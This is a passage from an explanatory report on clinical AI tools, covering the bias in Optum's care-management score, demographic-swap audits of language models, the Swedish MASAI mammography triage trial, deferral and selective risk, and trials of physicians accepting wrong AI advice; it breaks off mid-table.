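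In public, the company was more defensive. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use information other than cost. UnitedHealth said the study had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, as intended. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive that the discriminatory results were unlawful in the state, whether intentional or not. They told the company either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

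Industry analyst Cynthia Burghard told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered just one medical centre and asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with how the hospital used it. The developer's national replication largely resolves her doubts about the score, but it doesn't show how doctors elsewhere responded to it. A hospital that gave its doctors better information or fewer names to consider might have done better.

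The correction seems to have spread slowly. Obermeyer told the Senate committee in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, although he gave no figures. He wants public programmes to pay for a tool only if its developer states exactly what it predicts and it remains accurate on independent data, both overall and in protected groups. He has an interest in the matter because he co-founded a company that offers such evaluations, though he describes the service as free and philanthropically supported.

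Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues also wrote a guide for hospitals, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021). They advise hospitals to list every algorithm they use, screen each one for bias, retrain or suspend those that fail, and make a senior person responsible for maintaining the list. Screening starts with writing down what the tool should predict and what it actually predicts. A hospital that skipped this step and checked only how accurately Impact Pro forecast costs would have found it equally good for Black and White patients. UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* reports that health systems approached the researchers for help without much prompting.

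### How an average hides a group

Other tools have the right target but estimate it poorly for some patients. The playbook's example is the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. It performed poorly in Black patients, probably because its makers developed it mostly on White patients.

Overall sensitivity can conceal a failure of this kind, as it did for the younger patients in the constructed example. How bad the hidden failure can be depends on the size of the group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and 100 of them belong to a particular subgroup. A tool flags 60 of those 100 and 840 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 60% in the subgroup and 93.3% in everyone else, and the overall figure is

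0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% = 90%.

A hospital that knows only the 90% would probably be satisfied. Yet the subgroup makes up a tenth of the ill patients and accounts for 40 of the 100 missed cases. It could be worse still. A tool that flags all of the other 900 patients and nobody in the subgroup also has an overall sensitivity of 90%. If a subgroup makes up a share w of the ill patients and overall sensitivity is s, the lowest sensitivity the subgroup could have is

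(s − (1 − w)) / w,

or zero where this is negative. Even an overall sensitivity of 95% guarantees only 50% for a tenth of the patients. The smaller the group, the less the average says about it.

The remedy is to measure sensitivity in each subgroup, with enough ill patients in each for a reliable result. Deciding what to do about a difference is harder. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes several definitions of fairness, including equal sensitivity across groups, and warns that patient populations and the consequences of errors differ. Some of these definitions conflict. Suppose a tool catches 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in two groups, but the disease affects 10% of one group and 20% of the other. A patient with an alert then has a 47% chance of disease in the first group and a 67% chance in the second. The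 error rates are equal, but a clinician who responds to every alert the same way will overtreat the first group more often.

### Changing only the patient's description

Language models raise the problem in another form because they work from free text, and a clinical note may mention a patient's race, income, housing or insurance anywhere. To test whether such details affect a model's answers, researchers write several versions of one case that differ only in how they describe the patient, and compare the answers.

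Comparing two versions of one case doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which is often uncertain in triage. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* tests how changes in sex and race affect language models' triage of emergency patients. It uses hospital records in which the "correct" urgency level is a nurse's first assessment. The paper warns that those assessments are prone to mistakes. A model that matched them perfectly would also reproduce any bias in them. The comparison avoids that problem, although it can't show which of two different answers is right.

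In a large study of this type, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models occasionally changed the urgency level, tests, treatment or mental health evaluation when only the patient's background had changed. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients.

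Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some patients. Judging the harm requires knowing the base rate, because a sevenfold increase would raise a 1% rate to 7% but a 10% rate to 70%.

Chinese models also show this pattern. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three widely used ones, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and found that bias varied with the model and the task. Qwen recommended transfer to another facility more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication. Sex, ethnicity, income and insurance mattered more than education. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, cites a study in which GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced,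 predicted death rates of 56.54% for White patients and up to 62.25% for Black patients.

All these results call for caution. The Mount Sinai researchers call theirs a snapshot of model behaviour, and developers have released many models since. Several audits also use invented cases. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested models on simulated clinic cases in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, and Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) used 100 synthetic emergency cases in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. A short invented case may give a demographic label more weight than it would have in a full medical record. Tessler and colleagues therefore varied the amount of clinical detail as well as the description of the patient.

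A more basic objection is that some differences are good medicine. A young woman with abdominal pain needs a pregnancy test, but a man with the same pain doesn't. A patient without a home may need admission for an infection that another patient could treat at home. An audit therefore shouldn't expect identical answers for every version of a case. But this objection applies to some findings much more than others. Income doesn't change what a CT scan can reveal about a head injury. If the patient can't afford the scan, the doctor should discuss that with the patient, and the model should still list the scan. For mental health assessments, real differences in risk between groups could justify some variation, though a sixfold or sevenfold difference would need strong evidence. An audit is easier to interpret if clinicians decide beforehand which details should change the answer, and by roughly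 how much.

A reviewing physician would struggle to notice any of this, because the screen shows only the recommendation for the patient in the room, not the one a richer patient would have received. "No further testing" is plausible in many emergency cases, so checking whether the model's advice sounds reasonable would not catch the error. The doctor could catch it by working out the right tests independently.

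Deleting demographic details from the text before it goes to the model would prevent some of these differences, but it would also remove facts that a doctor needs. It wouldn't have helped with Impact Pro, which had no information about race. The care-management score would also pass a test that changes only the patient's stated race, because both versions would get the same score. Hospitals need that test for language models, but they also need to compare each tool's output with patients' actual health, group by group.

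## Mammography triage: a score that decides how many radiologists look

Hospitals were already using the sepsis alert and the care-management score widely when outside researchers found their faults. In Swedish breast cancer screening, researchers tested a triage tool in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. A radiologist read every scan, and the software's score determined whether a second radiologist read it too.

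### Two readers for every scan

Radiologists rarely find cancer when they read screening mammograms (X-rays of the breasts). In the Swedish trial's control group, they found it in 5 of every 1,000 women. After reading a scan, they either clear the woman or recall her for further tests. A small tumour is easy to overlook, so European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 scans for each extra cancer.

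The two readings aren't always independent. Germany requires two radiologists to read independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Skåne, the region of southern Sweden that ran the trial, the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion. Either reader can refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

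Even two readers miss some tumours. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. When researchers re-examined the earlier scans, about 20% to 30% of interval cancers already showed highly suspicious signs. Better reading could therefore catch more of them, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

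### How the score divided the work

The trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated to put about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten scans had only one reader. The software failed to score 0.7% of scans, which were meant to get standard double reading.

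The software also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to read each scan without the marks before turning them on. They could see the score from the start, however, and Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain that this was deliberate. Knowing the score should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans, where cancer is rare, and miss fewer tumours on high-scoring ones, where it is common. But the radiologist opened a low-scoring scan expecting to find nothing, and no colleague would read it afterwards. As a precaution, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read these scans alone.

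### More cancers, fewer readings

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. But both groups had the same number of lowest-grade in situ cancers, which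 carry most of that risk.

Radiologists were told to recall every woman whose scan was in roughly the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, Hernström and colleagues report. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the software put 490 scans in this group. Radiologists recalled 189 of the women, 136 of whom had cancer, according to Springer Medicine. Recalling all 490 would have meant further tests for about 300 more women. Doctors who received the care-management score corrected little of its bias, but these radiologists had the advantages of seeing the evidence itself and soon learning from follow-up tests whether a recall had been right.

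The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because screening-day results can look good even when a program misses more tumours. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found a rate 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did, but it did not establish a decrease. The ecancer press text *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% as an effect of the AI, while Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that the study was not large enough to show superiority.

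Reported sensitivity was also higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8% without, while specificity (the share of healthy women whom screening clears) was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which gives 338 of about 420 with AI and 262 of about 355 without. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of women with cancer, so most of the 65 extra cases in the AI group are probably tumours that would otherwise have come to light later or not at all. Finding such a tumour at screening raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancer. If AI is finding harmful tumours earlier, the next screening rounds should turn up fewer advanced ones.

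### What MASAI did not test

MASAI compared standard care with a combination of triage, visible scores and marks, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A programme that uses a score to drop the second reader but gives the first reader no marks would be relying on evidence from a different arrangement. The trial also used one AI product, one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists at a single reading centre, in a country that recalls few women. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

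As with the care-management score, a good average could hide worse results for one group. The trial did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women in its target population have an immigrant background. Against the trend, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). These tumours can be faint on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers. Chance could explain the difference, but a smaller Spanish study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI. A retrospective study did not find that these cancers tend to get low scores, so the cause is unclear.

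Studies elsewhere mostly agree that AI support helps radiologists find more cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, reports that Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recall rates stayed stable. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and the reading workload fell by a third. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences may account for part of the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection was 13.8% higher with AI support in Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan. It also calculates a pooled estimate for three prospective studies, including MASAI, but advises against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast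 cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several Swedish and Danish programmes have already adopted AI, largely because they lack staff, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

### Coverage and selective risk

In MASAI, the software never decided a case alone. Other designs use deferral, in which a tool decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a clinician. Deferral could also be used for prescription renewal requests.

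Two numbers describe such a tool. Coverage is the share of cases it settles, and selective risk is its error rate among those cases. If c is the tool's confidence in its answer and τ is the threshold below which it defers, then

coverage = P(c ≥ τ)

selective risk = P(answer is wrong | c ≥ τ).

Raising τ lowers coverage. If confidence is informative, it also lowers selective risk, because the deferred cases contain more than their share of errors.

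Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 82 wrong. It is highly confident in 600 of its readings, fairly confident in 250 and unsure of 150. One hundred of the scans come from a group of patients for whom the tool's confidence doesn't predict its accuracy. It gets a fifth of these scans wrong at every level of confidence.

| Cases the tool settles | Coverage | Selective risk, all patients | Group of 100 | Other 900 |
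|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 8.2% (82 of 1,000) | 20% (20 of 100) | 6.9% (62 of 900) |
| All but the unsure | 85% | 4.4% (37 of 850) | 20% (14 of 70) | 2.9% (23 of 780) |
| Only the highly confident | 60% | 2.0% (12 of 600) | 20% (8 of 40) | 0.7% (4 of 560) |

Deferral cuts selective risk from 8.2% to 2.0% for patients as a whole but leaves it unchanged in the smaller group. Without deferral, the smaller group's error rate is about three times that of the other patients. At 60% coverage, the ratio rises to 28, and the group accounts for 8 of the 12 remaining errors but only 40 of the 600 settled cases.

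Those 12 errors are also the most dangerous kind, because the tool assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, so no clinician sees the scan. Raising the threshold further would catch some of them only if the tool assigned them slightly lower confidence than its correct answers.

Selective risk also excludes clinicians' errors on the deferred cases. Suppose clinicians get 10% of these cases wrong. Handing over the 150 unsure cases replaces the tool's 45 errors with 15 and reduces the total from 82 to 52. Handing over the next 250 replaces 25 tool errors with 25 clinician errors. Selective risk falls by more than half in that second step, but patients gain nothing and clinicians have 250 more scans to read. A hospital should therefore ask for the combined error rate of the tool and the clinicians.

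### When deferral widens the gap

Real datasets contain groups like the invented one. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested deferral on five image and text datasets. As the models deferred more cases, average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy in the worst-served group rose more slowly, fluctuated or fell. In one language task, deferring half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, widening the gap from 12 points to 20.

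The medical example used chest X-rays and a model that detected pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. Deferral barely improved accuracy for these patients, and at some thresholds it lowered it.

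Jones and colleagues explain the effect with the margin, which they define as the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. At threshold τ, the remaining right answers have margins of at least τ, and the remaining wrong ones have margins of −τ or below. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is then 69% without deferral and rises to 82% at τ = 1. If the centre is −0.5, accuracy starts at 31% and falls to 18%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves that includes the bell curve, deferral helps a group if the model is right about it more than half the time and harms it otherwise.

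These are older models, and the team chose datasets in which models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts. The study therefore shows that deferral can widen gaps, but not how often it does so in clinics. As a partial remedy, the team trained models to do as well as possible on the worst-served group, and deferral then improved accuracy for every group. That method requires group labels in the training data, which hospitals may not have; MASAI, for example, had no data on ethnicity.

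### Learning when to defer

A fixed confidence threshold does not account for whether a clinician would do better than the diagnostic tool. In 2022, researchers at Google, DeepMind and other institutions described CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when clinicians do better (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*). It uses the tool's score, the clinicians' verdict and the confirmed diagnosis from each case to estimate at which scores clinicians have been right more often than the tool. It defers new cases with those scores to clinicians. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much a missed illness counts relative to a false alarm. The diagnostic tool itself stays unchanged, so a hospital could add CoDoC to a product it has already bought.

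The team tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. It found as many cancers as double reading, with 25% fewer false positives, and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. This implies that the software alone would have settled about two-thirds of the cases. But the test was a simulation on old scans, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical. No radiologist worked with the system, and it didn't affect any woman's care.

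The diagnostic tool raised significantly more false alarms than the radiologist among women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's scans, although it had no information about age, and this removed much of the difference. Deferral therefore narrowed a gap between groups, in contrast to the results of Jones and colleagues. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, however, CoDoC improved three of five commercial tuberculosis tools but not the two best. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues let a more flexible version train on the test answers. Even that version gained almost nothing, because the two tools' scores held almost no information about when a radiologist would do better.

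Later work has extended the idea to other organs. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for staging liver scarring on CT scans that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) tested a more cautious arrangement for photographs of the retina, in which software does the first reading, a person does the second, and an arbitrator resolves disagreements. This saves less human work than full deferral, but it gives a person the chance to catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

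### Clearing low-risk scans with no human reader

MASAI's figures make a good case for letting the AI clear some scans without a radiologist. In the interim analysis, 208 of the 244 cancers in the AI group were in scans that scored 10. The other 36 were among about 37,100 lower-scoring scans, or roughly one per 1,000. Reading those scans took about four-fifths of the radiologists' remaining work and found 15% of the cancers. Radiologists could spend that time on women with symptoms or on difficult scans. Cancer is probably rarer still among the lowest-scoring scans, so a programme could begin by clearing only those.

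ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, also provides some direct evidence, because it compared several combinations of readers on the same women's scans. The review that did not rely on a pooled estimate reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's standard for being no worse. Senior author Fredrik Strand said in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* that AI can now replace radiologists' readings as well as assist with them.

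"AI alone" understates the radiologists' role, however. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that scans flagged by the software went to a consensus meeting. Two radiologists also read every scan without seeing the AI's results, so no woman was cleared by the software alone. The study helps estimate how many cancers software would miss if it cleared scans, with a confidence interval that allows for up to 7% fewer detections, but it doesn't show that software can decide whom to recall.

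European programmes have long paid for a second reading that finds one extra cancer in about 2,300 scans. The only human reading of a low-scoring scan finds one in 1,000, more than twice that rate, so a programme that drops it should explain why it valued the second reading. The comparison is weaker for the very lowest scores, where the yield may be well below one per 1,000. A programme would need to know the yield for the exact scores it means to clear.

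Radiologists also do more than look for tumours. In MASAI, 15% of recalls in the AI group were for symptoms that women had reported, such as a lump, which an image score can't take into account. Radiologists recalled other women because the image was poor. A programme could handle much of this with a rule that refers the case to a person whenever a woman reports a symptom or the software can't process the scan.

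Undetected failure is harder to guard against. If a new X-ray machine or a software update made the tool miss more tumours, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers up to two years later. Spot checks would help even less than in the constructed example, because there is only about one cancer per 1,000 cleared scans. If one radiologist read every scan, missed tumours would start to turn up in routine work.

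The evidence is good enough for a programme like Skåne's to drop the second reader for low-scoring scans, provided it keeps the rest of the MASAI arrangement. The evidence doesn't yet justify dropping the first reader too. ecancer reports that the trial's lead author said the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. A direct test would randomly assign low-scoring scans to one reader or none and count the interval cancers, as MASAI did when comparing one reader with two.

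## What physicians do when the AI's advice is wrong

With most of the tools described so far, a clinician has to catch the mistakes. Hospital records show only indirectly how well this works, because nobody notes at the time which advice was wrong. Researchers can test it directly by knowingly giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

### The Lahore trial

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran such a test between 20 June and 15 August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Besides their usual reference sources, they could choose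 whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle and clinically significant, but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

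The main outcome in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025) was a diagnostic reasoning score from 0 to 100% for each case. Physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely and up to three next steps. They earned one point for each plausible diagnosis. For the findings, final diagnosis and next steps, they earned one point for a partly correct or reasonable answer and two for the best one. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

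| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although both groups saw the same advice in three. If the errors affected scores only on the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

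The trial was small, but the confidence intervals are far from zero. It shows that after 20 hours of training, these physicians were still vulnerable to errors that their medical education should have let them spot. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial doesn't show that it was useless.

### Wrong AI advice or wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A physician who got the same errors from a senior colleague or an outdated textbook might have done just as badly. The trial can't rule this out because both groups had advice from ChatGPT and neither received the same errors from a human source.

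Older research gives the objection some support. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* cites a study of diagnostic suggestions in which physicians were more likely to accept correct ones than to reject incorrect ones. If this is generally true, part of the loss in Lahore would have occurred whatever the source of the advice. A trial could test this by adding one group that receives no advice and another that receives the same text under a colleague's name.

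The objection is right about the cause, but it matters less to a hospital deciding whether to install such a tool. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient whether the physician trusted the AI or was persuaded by the written advice itself. A model can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's mistake affects only the patients that colleague discusses.

The choice of remedy depends on why physicians follow wrong advice. If they trust advice more because it comes from an AI, reminding them that AI makes mistakes could help. But if any plausible text would have misled them, a general reminder will do little, and they would need a reason to doubt the particular recommendation or a judgment of their own to compare it with.

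### How often wrong advice prevails

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which wrong AI advice made radiologists much less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The drop was much larger among inexperienced radiologists, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

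Other experiments found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they changed their answer to match the AI's only 67 times. Of those changes, 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one, about 7% of all assessments with advice, and 29 did the reverse. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

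*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that found even less harm. Accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and only 12 (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. However, the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, so pathologists adopted a harmful error in about one in ten of the cases where the model was wrong. A hospital that wants to know how well its staff catch errors needs the one-in-ten figure, because the 0.2% would be low with a very accurate tool even if nobody checked its advice.

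### When advice helps more than it harms

Physicians can also fail by ignoring good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them.

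Later trials found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models as a source of second opinions, summarises two of them. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI opinions improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether physicians received them before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

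AI advice can both help and harm the same group of physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

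Two rates explain most of this result. Let a be the share of cases in which a physician who is wrong adopts correct advice, and k the share in which a physician who is right keeps that answer against wrong advice. Then

change in accuracy ≈ a × P(physician wrong, AI right) − (1 − k) × P(physician right, AI wrong).

In this study, the physician was initially wrong and CORA right in 171 of 736 decisions (23.2%), and physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of these (a). The physician was initially right and CORA wrong in 48 decisions (6.5%), and physicians kept their right answer in 64.6% of these (k). The formula gives a gain of 14.9 percentage points and a loss of 2.3, for a net gain of 12.6 points. The measured gain was 11.8 points because physicians also dropped a few right answers for other reasons.

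With the same habits, these physicians would gain nothing from a tool if the second kind of case were about 1.8 times as common as the first. The advice in the flawed Lahore cases was always wrong, so only the loss could appear, and the result is compatible with the trials that found a benefit. A rise in average accuracy mostly shows that the tool is good, and it can hide that physicians catch only two-thirds of the errors that matter.

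### A traffic light beside the advice

The Lahore researchers then tested a remedy, which they described in a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 72 physicians with AI training. Each again diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations, now from ChatGPT-5.1, but this time both groups received the three planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a confidence rating with a red, orange or green light.

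According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software uses the mean to set the light. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. If the usual accuracy is 85% and the ratings are 95%, 90% and 55%, the mean is 80% and the light is red. Three ratings of 80% would also produce a red light, so the physician can't tell from the light whether all three ratings were somewhat low or one was much lower than the others.

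Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the two cues scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the real benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Because the physicians saw both cues, the trial can't show which one worked, but the light seems more likely. Half of the recommendations were wrong, while a leading model's accuracy on standard tests is normally far above 50%, so the reminder on its own would probably have encouraged more trust than the recommendations in these six cases deserved.

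The planted errors may also make the light look more effective than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 both produced the original advice and rated the altered version. It is likely to give a low rating when researchers have replaced its diagnosis with a different one. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it will probably rate that answer highly, and only the other two models can lower the mean rating. A trial using the model's own mistakes would be a harder and more useful test.

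### What a single answer leaves out

The physicians without the light saw a single recommendation in fluent prose, which is what most language models provide. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a breathless patient a 40% probability of pneumonia, 35% of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and 25% of heart failure. The screen shows only pneumonia, just as it would if the probability were 95%. Even if all three probabilities are right, the recommendation will be wrong for six in ten such patients.

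The most likely diagnosis also isn't always the one to act on first. Suppose that a delay in treatment does 2 units of harm in pneumonia, 10 in embolism and 3 in heart failure. Leaving aside the side effects of treatment, the expected harm is

treating only pneumonia: 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.25

treating only embolism: 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.55.

A physician who saw all three probabilities would probably order a scan for a clot at once. One who saw only "pneumonia" might check it against the symptoms, find that it fits, as it does, and prescribe antibiotics, leaving the patient's embolism untreated. The FDA also considers the number of options on the screen when it decides whether software is a medical device.

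Asking the model several times can recover some of the missing information. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answer can vary between attempts. Assume that the model names each diagnosis as often as its probability suggests. The chance that three attempts all give the same diagnosis is then

0.40³ + 0.35³ + 0.25³ ≈ 12%.

In the other 88% of cases, the physician would see that the model's answers conflict. If the probabilities were 95%, 3% and 2%, all three attempts would agree about 86% of the time. Agreement among answers can therefore indicate confidence. The Lahore light instead had three models rate a single answer, rather than each produce their own.

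Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently, all three will be wrong together in one case in 1,000. If they always fail on the same cases, all three will be wrong together in one case in ten, and the second and third models add nothing. Real models learn from much of the same text, so their rate of shared error probably falls between these two figures.

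Asking the AI the same question again also won't show whether its answer depends on the wording. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the question gave survival rates, but in only 12% when it gave the same facts as death rates. Physicians have shown the same bias, with a gap of 34 points rather than 63. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may be more consistent, but a physician who sees one answer to one wording can't tell whether a different wording would have changed it.

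### Why stated confidence can be wrong

A simpler remedy is to have the model state its confidence as a percentage, but a language model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing in the process ensures that the number is well calibrated. Chanda and colleagues note that language models cannot flag when their outputs should be distrusted.

The Lahore team averaged three ratings because a single model can be miscalibrated. Averaging works when the models err in different directions, since a rating that is 15 points too high cancels one that is 15 points too low. But if all three ratings are 15 points too high, the mean is too, and a wrong recommendation may get an orange light instead of a red one.

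The models can also rate only the information they receive. If the note omits that the breathless patient had a long flight last week, all three may rate pneumonia highly, and their agreement will be misleading. The physician can still ask the patient about recent travel. To find out whether the models' stated confidence is reliable, a hospital would have to check its calibration on many of its own cases, both overall and in different groups of patients.

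Showing more options is another possibility, but the best direct test was disappointing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval) |
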